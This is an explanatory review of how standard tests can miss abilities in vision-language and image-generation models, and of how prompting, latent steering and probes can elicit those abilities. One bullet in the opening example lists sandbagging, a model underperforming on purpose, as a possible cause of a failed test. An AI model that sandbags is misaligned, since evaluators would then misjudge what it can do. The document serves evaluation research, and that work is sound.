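# Hidden capabilities in multimodal models: what standard tests miss and how elicitation can reveal it

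## What it means for a test to miss a capability

A multimodal model is an AI model that takes in or produces more than one kind of data, such as text, images, video or sound. The most familiar kind is the vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and answers in text. Others generate pictures or video from a written prompt. Researchers, companies and government institutes test these models to learn what they can do, mostly by giving them a fixed set of tasks and scoring their outputs. A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability, or that it has the ability but the test failed to bring it out. Elicitation means bringing out such abilities through better prompts, clearer images, tools, more attempts and sometimes further training.

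Suppose a VLM receives a photograph of a street and the question "What is the number of the house with the green door?" The plate on that house reads 127. The test marks the model's answer wrong, which could happen for any of the following reasons.

- The software that prepares images shrank the photograph, and the digits were a smear before the model received anything.
- The digits survived, and the part of the model that processes images kept them, but the part that writes the answer did not use them.
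- The wording of the question steered the model to something else, perhaps a second green door further down the street.
- The model read the number correctly and the answer format spoiled it. A scoring program that expects "127" may reject "No. 127, on the left".
- The model withheld the number, because its training discourages locating private homes or because it was sandbagging, which means performing below its ability on purpose.
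- The ability is absent. The model cannot read digits on a plate, however large they are and however the question runs.

The results file shows the same zero in every case.

### From pixels to an answer, and from a prompt to pixels

Most VLMs have three parts: a vision encoder, a projector and a language model. Before any of them runs, software resizes the photograph to dimensions the model accepts, or cuts it into tiles. The vision encoder then divides the image into small square patches and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers. Over many layers, the encoder mixes information between these vectors, so each one also carries some information about its patch's surroundings. The projector, usually a small network, converts the vectors into the form in which the language model receives words. The converted vectors are called visual tokens. The language model processes them along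 with the words of the question and writes its answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time.

The digits can be lost when the encoder shrinks the image. Suppose a photograph is 4,000 pixels wide and the digits are 60 pixels tall. An encoder common in open models of 2023 and 2024 accepted images 336 pixels wide and cut them into patches of 14 by 14 pixels. The photograph shrinks about twelvefold, which leaves the digits 5 pixels tall and the whole plate about the size of one patch out of 576. Newer models accept much larger images, so they can preserve smaller digits, but there is still a size below which digits are lost. No later part of the model can restore the detail that the encoder has lost. The language model can still guess, sometimes well. If the neighbouring plates read 125 and 129, a model that has not read the plate at all could reasonably guess 127.

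A text-to-image diffusion model runs from text to pixels. In training, a program mixes random noise $\epsilon$ into an image and gives the network the noisy result $x_t$, together with a vector $h$ that encodes the caption. The network learns to predict the noise by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, h)\rVert^2,$$

where $t$ marks how much noise the program added and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's prediction. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise, subtracts part of the predicted noise, and repeats this for some tens of steps, with $h$ steering each one. Diffusion-based video generators do the same to a whole stack of frames.

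A user can steer such a model by changing the prompt and hoping that the new words are encoded as a useful $h$. A researcher with access to the internals can instead change $h$, or the vectors further inside the network, directly, which is called a latent intervention. The difference matters because *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (Park, Okawa and colleagues, 2024) reports small-scale experiments in which image generators acquired abilities before naive prompting could reach them. Naive prompting means asking once, in the ordinary input form, with no further help.

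### Capability under a budget

Everything fixed in a test besides the model makes up the evaluation protocol: the prompt, the image size, the tools, the number of attempts, the answer format and the scoring. A definition of capability has to say what happens when the protocol changes. Let $E(B)$ be the set of elicitation methods that someone can carry out within a budget $B$ of money, computing time, attempts and effort. Let $S(m,t,e)$ be the score of model $m$ on task $t$ under method $e$. Then

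$$C_B(m,t) = \max_{e \in E(B)} \mathbb{E}\,[S(m,t,e)].$$

Capability is the highest expected score that any method within the budget $B$ achieves. The expected score of a single protocol $e_0$ from the set $E(B)$ is therefore a lower bound on capability. The shortfall, $C_B(m,t) - \mathbb{E}[S(m,t,e_0)]$, is the elicitation gap. Because nobody can search all of $E(B)$, people report the difference between a standard protocol and the best one they tried, which probably understates the gap.

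The gap between what a test measures and what a model can do can be large. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists techniques such as prompts that break a task into steps, access to a Python interpreter or the internet, choosing the best of several responses, and agent scaffolds (control programs that run a model through repeated rounds of work). It estimates that such techniques improve performance about as much as multiplying training compute by five to twenty. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) therefore argue in *Frontier Lag* that a capability claim which omits the elicitation conditions is a claim about only one test configuration. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026), on the governance of offensive AI, recommends that companies publish capability results as lower bounds and disclose the conditions, so that others know what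 the tests covered.

The definition needs a budget because, without one, random guessing would count as a capability. A program that prints three random digits will eventually produce 127. If it gets 1,000 attempts and any hit counts as a success, it has a 63% chance of "reading" the plate. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, make the same point with an imaginary model that ignores its input and picks every token at random. It could produce any correct answer, yet hardly any claim about its abilities would be true. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, note that real language models have a milder version of this problem because they assign some probability to almost every sequence of tokens. The definition therefore counts only what a model can produce within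 finite sampling and search.

The expectation in the formula also matters, because the best score among many prompts is partly luck. Suppose fifty prompts each have a true accuracy of 50% and are each tested on 100 questions. If their errors are independent, the highest-scoring prompt will get about 61% by chance, and a tester who reports that figure overstates the capability. Retesting that prompt on new questions removes the bias.

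Evaluators also have some freedom in what they count as the model. Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with its core mathematical function and treat everything else, such as prompts and sampling settings, as background conditions. But they allow that anything evaluators hold fixed across all tests may as well count as part of the model. In a VLM, the image resizer is the component that is hard to classify. If a company's service always shrinks photographs the same way, it makes sense to count the resizer as part of the model being tested. A researcher who has the model's weights can change the resizer, so for her it is part of the test protocol.

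### When the lower bound fails

The inequality is about scores. It becomes a statement about ability only if a high score requires the ability, and often it does not.

A model can pass a test without the capability being tested if it uses a shortcut. *AI now beats humans at basic tasks* describes a classifier that seemed to recognise skin cancer from photographs. An important cue was whether the picture included a ruler, because photographs of harmless tumours were less likely to include one. Inferring a house number from its neighbours is the same kind of shortcut. A model can also pass because of contamination, where test items have leaked into the training data. Harding and Sharadin cite work showing that GPT-4 had largely memorised a well-known dataset of cause-and-effect pairs, so its correct answers on those pairs were poor evidence of causal reasoning. Finally, the prompt can contain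 the answer. A model told to output 57 whatever the question will answer 23 + 34 correctly.

Taking the maximum score from a wide search over prompts and image treatments makes this worse, because it selects whatever raises the score, whether that is the ability itself or a leak or shortcut.

Harding and Sharadin offer a test for telling these apart. An output counts as evidence for an ability if it changes when the relevant part of the input changes and stays the same when something irrelevant changes. With the house number, one would edit the digits on the plate and leave the neighbouring numbers unchanged. A model that reads the plate will give the new number, while one that interpolates between 125 and 129 will still answer 127. Repainting a distant car should not change either model's answer. Harding and Sharadin acknowledge that the test cannot separate two abilities that produce the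 same behaviour in every circumstance, and that it is often unclear how far one must reword a question before memorised answers stop helping. For those cases they suggest looking inside the model.

Additional training breaks the bound in a different way, by changing $m$. A model fine-tuned on 50,000 labelled house numbers is a new model, so its score is not a lower bound on what the old one could do. $E(B)$ can still include a small amount of fine-tuning, provided the budget specifies the size of the training set. Testers of dangerous capabilities have good reason to include it, since anyone who downloads an open model can fine-tune it.

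### Competence and performance

The idea that behaviour can fall short of knowledge is much older than VLMs. Noam Chomsky introduced it into linguistics in the 1960s as the distinction between competence, what a speaker knows, and performance, how the speaker uses that knowledge on a given occasion. Native speakers stumble over long sentences because their memory is limited, even though their knowledge of grammar is intact. Park and colleagues give the example of a bilingual person who normally speaks her first language. An observer who never gives her a reason to switch will see no sign that she knows the second. *Second-Order Systematicity of Associative Learning* gives a simpler example, similar to the shrunken photograph, of someone whose view is blocked but who has not lost the ability to read.

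The psychologist Chaz Firestone, in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), applied the distinction to machine vision. He drew on research on infants, who drop their toys as if they knew nothing of gravity, yet stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one that rests on a surface. Their poor motor control hides what they know. Image classifiers are limited in other ways, such as having to choose from a fixed set of labels. This partly explains why a network of that period might make the seemingly bizarre choice of labeling a meaningless noise pattern "crossword puzzle". When experimenters gave people the same patterns and the same labels to choose from, people agreed with the network more often than chance would predict.

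The distinction could seem to excuse every failure, since one can always blame the test. Firestone replies with cases where a fairer test confirmed that the capability was absent. Researchers who suspected that chimpanzees merely lacked the vocal tract for speech taught one of them, Nim Chimpsky, sign language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never acquired the syntax. In machine vision, nine convolutional networks (the standard image classifiers of the 2010s) stayed at or near chance when asked whether two shapes were the same or different, and neither image sharpness nor the available answers could explain the failure. Those networks are long obsolete, and we can infer little about current models from the result, but researchers can still use the same method of removing a suspected obstacle and checking whether the failure remains. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in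 Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2026) restates the distinction for present-day systems, citing later evidence that incidental demands of a task can mask what a model can do.

The best-known precedent in AI involves text alone. BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks for language models released in 2022, included several on which models at the time did badly. Park and colleagues recount that scores rose sharply when follow-up work had models write out intermediate steps before answering, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. Many current models work through such steps by default, often with a setting that turns this on or off. Of the full-text papers on such models that Gringras and Salahshoor audited, only 21.2% disclose whether the setting was on or off.

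### Revealing and supplying

Chain-of-thought prompting seems to have revealed an ability rather than supplied one, provided the budget covers the extra computation. The prompt carried no facts about the tasks, and the model produced the intermediate steps itself. Other cases are harder to judge, but all the evidence on hidden capabilities raises the same question of whether an intervention brought out an ability or supplied information or skill that the model lacked.

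In the house number example, one intervention reveals one capability and substitutes for another. A person crops the original photograph to the plate and enlarges it, and the model answers 127. The model can evidently read digits, but the person found the plate for it, and the crop restored pixels that the resizer had discarded. The result doesn't show whether the model could have located the green door in the full street.

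For training, Li and Liu give the distinction a mathematical form. They start from a common kind of reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers while penalising distance from the original model. If $p_0(y|x)$ is the original probability of answer $y$ to input $x$, $R$ the reward and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty, the best trained distribution is proportional to $p_0(y|x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$. For two answers $a$ and $b$ this gives

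$$\log\frac{q(a|x)}{q(b|x)} = \log\frac{p_0(a|x)}{p_0(b|x)} + \frac{R(x,a)-R(x,b)}{\beta}.$$

Suppose the original model answers 121 half the time and 127 once in a thousand. The right answer, 127, starts 500 times less likely than 121 and overtakes it once its reward advantage exceeds $\beta \ln 500$, about $6.2\beta$. Accuracy can then jump, although training has only reweighted answers the model could already produce. Li and Liu call this elicitation. If $p_0(127|x)$ is zero, no finite reward can raise it. Behaviours that need a chain of improbable intermediate steps fall between these two cases. Training has to be combined with search, tools or new information to reach them, and Li and Liu describe this as creating a capability. The boundary between eliciting and creating a capability depends on the budget, as does the definition of capability.

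They test for mere reweighting mainly by sampling the original model many times to see whether it already produces the behaviour. With images, this check needs a control because a rare correct answer may be a lucky guess. If the model answers 127 just as often when the plate reads 382 as when it reads 127, the samples give no evidence that it is reading the plate.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, approach the same distinction by measuring how much a model absorbs during fine-tuning. They record the model's loss (its degree of surprise) at each training label just before it learns from that label, subtract the average loss of the finished model on unseen data, and add up the differences:

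$$\mathrm{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\ell(\theta_{i-1};x_i,y_i) - L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)\right].$$

Here $\theta_{i-1}$ stands for the model's parameters before example $i$, and $\theta^*$ for the final ones. A VLM that can read plates and only needs to learn the answer format will reach its final loss after a few examples, so the sum stays small. A VLM that has to learn to read digits takes longer to get there, and the sum keeps growing. A small sum suggests a latent ability only if the final model is good at the task, because training on random labels also leaves the sum near zero. The measure is useful because, as Donoway and colleagues point out, a latent ability and an absent one can look identical before training. The difference matters for safety because a latent ability may need so little data and computing power that people with few resources could bring it out, whereas an ability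 that has to be taught sets a higher and more predictable barrier.

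## Training experiments with image generators

It is hard to tell whether a commercial image generator has a hidden ability, partly because outsiders seldom know which images it was trained on. If it draws a yellow strawberry, it may have combined two things it learned separately, or it may have copied a training image. Small training experiments avoid this problem because the experimenter makes all the images and leaves out a chosen combination. She trains a generator from scratch and saves copies of it along the way, called checkpoints. She can then test each checkpoint on the missing combination, first in the ordinary way and then with help. The claim that generators have hidden capabilities comes from an experiment of this kind by Park and colleagues.

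### Concept space

Park and colleagues assume that a few independent settings determine each image. In their main experiment, the settings are the colour and size of a circle. A process $\mathcal{G}$ turns a list of settings $z$ into an image. Concept space is the set of all possible $z$, with one axis for each concept. Large red circles are in one corner and small blue circles are in the opposite corner. To place a model's outputs in this space, the experimenter requests a class of images, such as small blue circles, and a separately trained classifier judges the colour and size of the results. Repeating this at every checkpoint traces the path of the outputs through concept space during training.

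The concept signal measures how sensitive the data are to a change in one concept:

$$\sigma_i = \left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{G}(z)}{\partial z_i}\right|.$$

An experimenter can set the strength of the colour signal by choosing the colours in the training data. If colours are written as amounts of red, green and blue between 0 and 1, a dataset with reds near (0.9, 0.1, 0.1) and blues near (0.1, 0.1, 0.9) has a strong colour signal, while one with the muddier shades (0.6, 0.4, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.4, 0.6) has a weak one. A network that ignores colour makes larger errors on the first dataset, so training pushes it harder to learn colour.

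They therefore define a model as capable of altering a concept if, for any class it saw in training, it can produce the class that differs only in that concept. The definition doesn't specify how to get the model to do this, and it sets no limit on the effort involved.

### Small blue circles

The training set held 2,048 images each of large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, placed at random on a canvas of 32 by 32 pixels. It included no small blue circles. The model's instructions gave colour and size as numbers, with no text. Training ran for 20,000 gradient steps, and a typical run took about 20 minutes on one graphics processor.

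The stronger a concept's signal, the sooner models learned it. A request for a small blue circle at first produced small red circles if the sizes differed more clearly than the colours, and large blue circles if the colours differed more clearly. Park and colleagues call this concept memorization, because the model falls back on a class from its training data. Later in training, the model's path through concept space turns sharply towards small blue circles. They suspected that at this turn the model can already vary colour and size separately, although an ordinary request does not yet make it do so.

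To test this, they took a dataset with a weak colour signal and tried three protocols on the checkpoints.

- **Naive prompting.** The experimenter enters the ordinary values for a small blue circle, with the colour at (0.4, 0.4, 0.6).
- **Overprompting.** She keeps the size and exaggerates the blue. Park and colleagues tried five colours, from the ordinary (0.4, 0.4, 0.6) to (0.05, 0.05, 0.95), and reported the highest accuracy.
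- **Linear latent intervention.** The model's embedding module turns the input into a vector $h$. The experimenter embeds the extreme blue (0.05, 0.05, 0.95) to obtain a direction for blueness, and projects $h$ onto it to get $h_{\text{blue}}$. She derives $h_{\text{large}}$ in the same way from a large size. The rest of the network then draws the image from
$$h' = h + \alpha\,h_{\text{blue}} - \beta\,h_{\text{large}}.$$
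Park and colleagues tried four values each of $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

They ran the experiment five times with different random seeds. Under naive prompting, some runs produced small blue circles almost every time from about 8,000 steps, while others kept failing until the end of training. Overprompting and the latent intervention began working at about 6,000 steps in all five runs. Classifier-free guidance, a standard technique that amplifies the effect of a prompt on each denoising step, also helped only after this point.

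The early failures are the best evidence that the interventions reveal an ability. If a push towards blue were enough to turn any small circle blue, it should have worked at step 3,000 too. Neither intervention uses a picture of a small blue circle. Reporting the best of five colours favours overprompting, especially as one of the five is the naive prompt, but luck is a poor explanation for reliable success in every run at a stage when naive prompting fails. The two interventions start working at the same point in training, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because the latent intervention gets its blue direction from the same extreme colour that overprompting uses. Park and colleagues did no significance tests.

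Park and colleagues also looked at what changes between step 6,000 and the point where ordinary prompts work. They put the embedding module from the end of training into earlier checkpoints, leaving the denoising network unchanged. In some runs, the patched model drew small blue circles on an ordinary request from about the time the other interventions began to work. The denoising network at that stage could evidently draw them if it received the right vector. The embedding module still had to learn to produce that vector from ordinary input, so they describe the late phase as aligning the input with representations the model already has. The patch does import weights from later in training, but those weights only turn the request into a vector. Patching did not help in other runs, so the explanation fits only part of the evidence.

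### Hidden ability or weak response

Yang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Swing-by Dynamics in Concept Learning and Compositional Generalization*, reproduce the order of learning in a much simpler network, whose whole task is to copy its input. Each of $s$ concepts has its own axis. The training examples for concept $p$ form a cluster at distance $\mu_p$ along that axis, with variance $v_p$, and the test is a point that combines all the concepts. In a one-layer linear network that starts near zero, the response to concept $p$ grows with training time $t$ as

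$$w_p(t) = 1 - e^{-a_p t}, \qquad a_p = v_p + \frac{\mu_p^2}{s}.$$

A response of 1 is a perfect copy. Suppose two concepts have distances of 1 and 2 and negligible variance. Then $a_p$ is 0.5 for the weak concept and 2 for the strong one. When the strong response reaches 80%, the weak one has reached only 33%. If size is the strong concept and colour the weak one, the network gets size right while the colour it produces is still far too faint.

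The equation also implies that overprompting could work on a network that has no hidden capability and merely responds too weakly to colour. If the network responds at a third of the proper strength, tripling the colour input gives the right output. The most extreme blue that Park and colleagues tried is 4.5 times as far as the ordinary blue from the midpoint between the two training colours, so it could compensate for a very weak response. A later embedding module could help for the same reason. The abrupt rise in accuracy does not rule this out, since a classifier that has to choose between red and blue can turn a gradual change into a jump.

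Under the budgeted definition of capability, the model has the capability on either reading, because entering a more extreme number uses none of the budget. Which reading is right matters for the further claim that models acquire such abilities suddenly.

In networks with more layers, the output can move towards the unseen combination, turn towards the training class with the strongest signal, and then return. Yang and colleagues confirmed in a text-conditioned diffusion model that accuracy on unseen combinations does not rise steadily. Someone who tests a single checkpoint while accuracy has dipped could mistake a temporary failure for a lasting inability.

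### Faces and missing words

Park and colleagues tried the same approach on CelebA, a set of labelled celebrity photographs, shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. They left out women with hats. After 2 million training steps, naive prompting still produced mostly women without hats, but with a latent intervention, accuracy on the missing class began to rise at about 500,000 steps. This is the study's clearest case of an ability that naive prompting never reached within the training budget. When smiling women were the missing class, the path through concept space also turned, but the model did not fully master the combination under naive prompting.

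Real captions leave out much of what a picture shows. Few people write "red strawberry", for example. Park and colleagues show a text-to-image model that draws a red strawberry when asked for a yellow one. They imitated such incomplete captions using images of circles and triangles. The training set contained red triangles but no blue ones, and they hid the word "red" in a chosen share of the red triangles' prompts. With no masking, the model learned to draw the unseen blue triangle. As the share grew, the triangles it drew for that prompt shifted from blue through purple to red. At 50% masking, three of five runs still failed under naive prompting after 2,000 steps, while overprompting reached 100% accuracy after about 1,000.

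In *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (2025), Farid, Sahay and colleagues independently found that incomplete descriptions cause this kind of damage. They trained diffusion models on simple shapes and randomly dropped each factor from the description 10% of the time. The models then failed on several unseen combinations, even though the test requests named every factor. Replacing exact values with two-valued labels made the results less stable, and doing both gave the worst results. The researchers used only ordinary requests, so some of these failures could hide abilities of the kind Park and colleagues found.

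### Steering towards 54 combinations

Aparicio Rodriguez, Miscouridou and Borovykh (2025), in *Concept Reachability in Diffusion Models*, varied the training data more widely. Their training images show two overlapping shapes on a black background, with captions such as "a red triangle behind a green square". Three shapes and three colours, with the two colours always different, give 54 combinations, and the balanced dataset has 1,000 images of each. They define a combination's reachability as the share of generated images that show it correctly when they request it with a given method, averaged over four trained models.

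They compare prompting with steering vectors, which they obtain as follows.

1. Collect images of the target combination and choose a starting caption $y$.
2. Add noise to the images, as in training, and have the model predict the noise while its weights stay frozen.
3. Adjust a vector $v$, added to the caption's encoding $\mathcal{E}(y)$, to minimise the prediction error
$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, \mathcal{E}(y)+v)\rVert^2.$$
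4. Generate new images from pure noise, with $v$ added at every step.

A second version adds the vector to the bottleneck, the narrow layer in the middle of the denoising network. This version was less reliable, especially when the target differed from the starting caption in several ways.

On balanced data, prompting and steering of the caption encoding both scored above 90%. Removing only the target combination changed little, and prompting still did best. Omitting a combination therefore does not by itself create a gap between the two methods if the other 53 include its parts often enough.

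The gap between prompting and steering appeared when whole concepts became rare in the training images. Reachability declined slowly until a concept was present in about 1% of the images, roughly 540 out of 54,000, and then dropped steeply. Below that threshold, steering generally worked better than prompting. When the training images never had a square in front, prompting could not produce one, while steering the caption encoding succeeded more than half the time. Steering also partly separated concepts that always appeared together in training. In one dataset, the rear shape was blue exactly when it was a circle. Steering could produce blue triangles and red circles in that position at moderate rates, while prompting failed.

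Steering also failed when the captions never named a concept. For example, Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues removed the rear shape's colour, so that captions read "a triangle behind a green square". Prompting then got the unnamed feature right about as often as guessing would, and steering did only somewhat better. When captions named fewer than two of the four features, average accuracy fell below 30%. In a version with CelebA faces, accuracy was about 50% when captions left out one of two attributes and about 25% when they left out both, again what guessing would give.

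These models can still draw the pictures they fail to produce on request. Red triangles behind green squares are in the training data, and since the two colours always differ, a triangle behind a green square comes out red about half the time. A set of four images therefore has a 94% chance of including at least one red triangle. However, the model gives the user no way to specify the colour. Users can get around this by generating several images and picking the right one, but then they, rather than the model, select the colour.

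With steering vectors, it is harder to tell whether the method reveals a capability or supplies it. A vector for the caption encoding has 5,120 adjustable numbers, and the fitting procedure tunes them on pictures of the target. Some of the success with squares in front may therefore come from the pictures, which show complete squares in exactly that position. A fitted vector cannot supply everything, since the same procedure failed with unnamed colours even though the vectors were fitted to pictures of the right colour. A sham control would better measure the vector's own contribution. An experimenter could fit a vector to pictures of stars in a model that has never seen a star, then count how many of the generated images contain stars.

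### How far the results extend

Park and colleagues hypothesise that generative models in general learn hidden capabilities suddenly and consistently. Later experiments give reasons for caution about how widely this applies. In *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?*, Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2026) point out that the earlier studies mostly used single objects and continuous inputs such as colour values, which cover the space of combinations densely. Their own experiments used scenes with several objects and discrete categories. They arranged the possible combinations in ten-by-ten grids and withheld up to eight of the ten diagonals of each grid from training. Accuracy on the unseen combinations fell as they withheld more diagonals. Larger datasets helped but did not prevent the decline.

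When the models got a colour wrong, it tended to be similar to the right one, and wrong counts were usually off by one, which suggests that the models had partly learned these concepts. Errors in the relative position of two objects followed no clear pattern. Jeong and colleagues also fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3, a large text-to-image model, on 1,500 pictures for each task. Its accuracy on spatial relations rose, but its counting got worse even as the training loss fell. All these tests used ordinary conditioning, so they show where naive prompting fails but not whether an intervention would correct some of the failures.

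Overprompting works only if the model responds sensibly to inputs outside its training range. Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested how far this extends in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* Models trained on circles with radii of 5 to 20 pixels drew a radius of 24 in every run but failed at 27 and above, and classifier-free guidance did not remove the limit. For rotated arrows, the outcome depended on the random seed. Four of ten runs handled every angle outside the training range, three made moderate errors, and three failed at the most distant angles. When overprompting fails, the reason may therefore be that the input is too extreme. Sethi and colleagues also found that models learned to combine concepts better from many combinations with a few images each than from few combinations with many images each.

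Results also depend on the type of generator. Farid and colleagues compared diffusion models with MaskGIT, which builds an image from a fixed vocabulary of codes. The diffusion models learned to produce unseen combinations on which MaskGIT struggled. Other models that predict continuous values also did well, even without a diffusion objective. Supporting a claim about generative models in general would also require intervention experiments on discrete models such as MaskGIT.

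### Large text-to-image models

In a small demonstration by Park and colleagues, overprompting improved unusual combinations in Stable Diffusion v1.4, an older public model. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues fitted steering vectors in version 1.5, using 200 target pictures for each concept. Steering turned some unrelated images into recognisable beakers. It was unreliable for a person walking left, and sometimes turned the walker to the right. Only 431 captions contain that phrase, compared with 3.45 million that contain "walking". For a black-and-white rainbow, steering produced some grey arcs, but also coloured ones and patterns like wood grain. As in the toy results, scarcity was easier to overcome than missing captions, but the evidence here is only a few examples.

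A method that needs no target pictures provides stronger evidence. Kang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Rare Text Semantics Were Always There in Your Diffusion Transformer*, applied it to Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX and a video generator. Such models can depict "a child riding a swing" but struggle with "a carrot riding a swing". At each denoising step and in each block of the network, the method finds the main directions in which the vectors for the prompt's words differ and stretches them by a factor of 1.3. It then rotates the remaining directions towards the one that separates the prompt from an empty prompt. Like overprompting, this amplifies distinctions already present in the input.

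On prompts that give a single object an unusual property, Stable Diffusion 3's score rose from 49 to 90 with the language model GPT-4o as judge, and from 33 to 85 with human judges. Kang and colleagues chose the factor of 1.3 on the same benchmark, which inflates the result somewhat, but almost certainly not by 40 points. On GenEval, a separate benchmark of common prompts, the same model's score for attaching attributes to the right objects rose from 0.36 to 0.61. The method also lowered one FLUX version's score on complex prompts with several objects from 78 to 72, and made another version less accurate on colours.

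The method is a good example of elicitation because it adds no pictures, facts or training. It does not show that these models can draw what they have never seen, because a rare combination may still occur somewhere in their training data. Park and colleagues could rule this out because they made every image themselves.

In *ELROND*, Skierś, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues (2026) use a different method that also avoids outside pictures. They generate 10,000 images from one prompt and take pairs of them. For each pair, they calculate how the prompt's encoding would have to change to move one image towards the other. The main directions in these changes become controls that a user can add to the encoding. In a toy model with known answers, the method recovered most of the true directions, though for circles it also found some spurious ones. In the large model SDXL, it exposed a wider range of variation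 than methods based on external representations. Because the directions come from differences among images the prompt already produces, the method is better suited to making rare outputs common than to finding combinations that never appear. *Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery* (2026) aims to produce these unseen combinations, also using structure inside a pretrained model. Its results support the idea that the model already encodes such combinations if it knows their parts.

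By contrast, *World-To-Image* (2025) describes a system that searches for reference images of things a generator does not know and gives them to the generator. The paper attributes the improvement to latent capacity in the generator. But the retrieved images supply the knowledge of what those things look like, so the system reveals at most the generator's ability to use that knowledge.

These studies of large generators all use fully trained models. None applies an intervention to successive training checkpoints, so they do not test whether hidden abilities arise suddenly at that scale.

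A model's ability can also depend on whether it answers in text or images. Unified multimodal models can do both, so researchers can test the same knowledge in each form. *Can Visual Generation Expand What Unified Multimodal Models Know?* (2026) reports that SenseNova-U1 got 88% of a set of number associations right in pictures and none in text. Averaged across categories of association, all three models tested did better in pictures, but SenseNova-U1 and BAGEL failed to draw the spatial associations.

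## What a vision-language model's internal states contain that its answers do not

A VLM can answer wrongly while the vectors inside it contain the information needed for the right answer. Researchers look for this information with a probe, a simple readout of a model's internal states. Some probes are small classifiers trained on labelled examples. Others need no training and only compare vectors, for instance to find which of four points in one image has the vector most like that of a marked point in another. If the probe gets the right answer when the model doesn't, the information reached at least the part of the model that the probe reads.

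An early example is *Vision language models are blind* (2024). VLMs of that time often could not tell whether two circles overlapped when the gap between them was small. The vectors from the encoder and the projector contained enough information for linear classifiers trained on them to solve the task, so the paper attributes the failure to the language model.

### Good encoders and near-chance answers

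Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in plain sight*, compared VLMs with a direct readout of their vision encoders on six tasks that depend mainly on vision, such as judging depth and matching points across two images. The readouts did well, while the VLMs' accuracy often fell to near chance. The VLMs' multiple-choice answers also resembled those they gave without any image, which suggests that the language model's biases determined many of them.

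Fu and colleagues tested three explanations. One was that visual information degrades as it passes through the model. They ran the readout at every layer, and it stayed about as accurate as on the encoder alone. Another was that the prompts were poor. They tried prompt-tuning, which adds a few vectors before the question and trains only those. The vectors need not correspond to any words, so the method can find prompts that nobody could write. Accuracy rose a little with 1, 5 or 10 vectors, but the gains levelled off quickly and most of the gap remained.

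The remaining explanation was that the language model underuses the visual information it receives. Fu and colleagues fine-tuned the encoder, the projector and the language model separately. *Hidden in plain sight* reports that tuning the language model did the most to raise accuracy, correct the biased answers and improve attention to the image. This test is less conclusive than the layer-by-layer readout, because training may have taught the language model a comparison it could not make before.

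In *Response Wide Shut?*, Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes after the encoder, after the projector and on the language model's output vectors. In LLaVA-NeXT, an open model from 2024, the probes identified dog breeds with 90.4% accuracy after the encoder, 87.2% after the projector and 37.5% on the output vectors. The model's written answers were right 31.0% of the time. Accuracy at counting up to four objects fell less, from about 95% to 81%.

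The dog figures partly reflect the probes' training on labelled pictures of the breeds, from which they could learn which name goes with which appearance. The VLM had little chance to learn this. Chandhok and colleagues found that only 0.17% of the fine-tuning examples for LLaVA models concerned dog breeds. A person who can tell two terriers apart but has never heard their names would fail the same question. The probe shows that the encoder separates the breeds, but not that the VLM can name them.

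The pattern reversed on spatial relations, where the written answers beat the probes. The language model receives the image only through the projector's vectors, so unless it was guessing from the wording, those vectors must have contained spatial information that the probes missed. The probes used the average of all the vectors in an image, which may blur where things are. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that information is absent.

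### Points and shapes without names

In *VLMs Need Words*, Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that vision-language models leave visual information unused because they tend to convert the image's contents into words and then reason with the words. This works for a bicycle's pedal but not for a joint in its frame that has no common name.

In Shahgir and colleagues' main test, a model receives two images. A label marks a reference point in the first, and the letters A to D mark four candidates in the second. The model has to pick the candidate that matches the reference point, and random guessing is right 25% of the time. They compare three ways of getting an answer.

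- **Direct answer.** They start the model's reply with "The correct answer is (" and the model adds a letter immediately.
- **Step-by-step answer.** The prompt asks the model to reason first. A separate language model then extracts the chosen letter from the text.
- **Readout.** They take the visual tokens that cover a square of 30 by 30 pixels around each point. If $R$ is the set of tokens for the reference and $O$ the set for one candidate, the score is
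$$\mathrm{MaxSim}(R,O)=\sum_{r\in R}\,\max_{o\in O}\,\cos(r,o).$$
Each reference token looks for its most similar token in the candidate's square, and the similarities add up. The candidate with the highest score wins. They repeat this at every layer of the language model and report the best layer.

The points come from SPair-71k, a collection of photograph pairs with marked object parts. Shahgir and colleagues sorted the points by hand into named and unnamed. They also built a cleaner version with drawn shapes, some familiar, such as stars and circles, and others squiggles, which are randomly generated closed curves. The table gives accuracy in per cent for two sizes of the open model Qwen3-VL. The gap is the readout's accuracy minus that of the better of the two text answers.

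| Task | Model | Direct | Step by step | Readout | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named points | 2B | 36.6 | 57.4 | 68.7 | 11.3 |
| Unnamed points | 2B | 32.4 | 42.2 | 60.2 | 18.0 |
| Named points | 8B | 53.8 | 65.3 | 68.6 | 3.3 |
| Unnamed points | 8B | 40.3 | 47.9 | 61.6 | 13.7 |
| Familiar shapes | 2B | 54.1 | 97.3 | 100 | 2.7 |
| Squiggles | 2B | 29.0 | 27.3 | 74.2 | 45.2 |
| Familiar shapes | 8B | 99.7 | 99.9 | 100 | 0.1 |
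| Squiggles | 8B | 57.1 | 37.7 | 86.1 | 29.0 |

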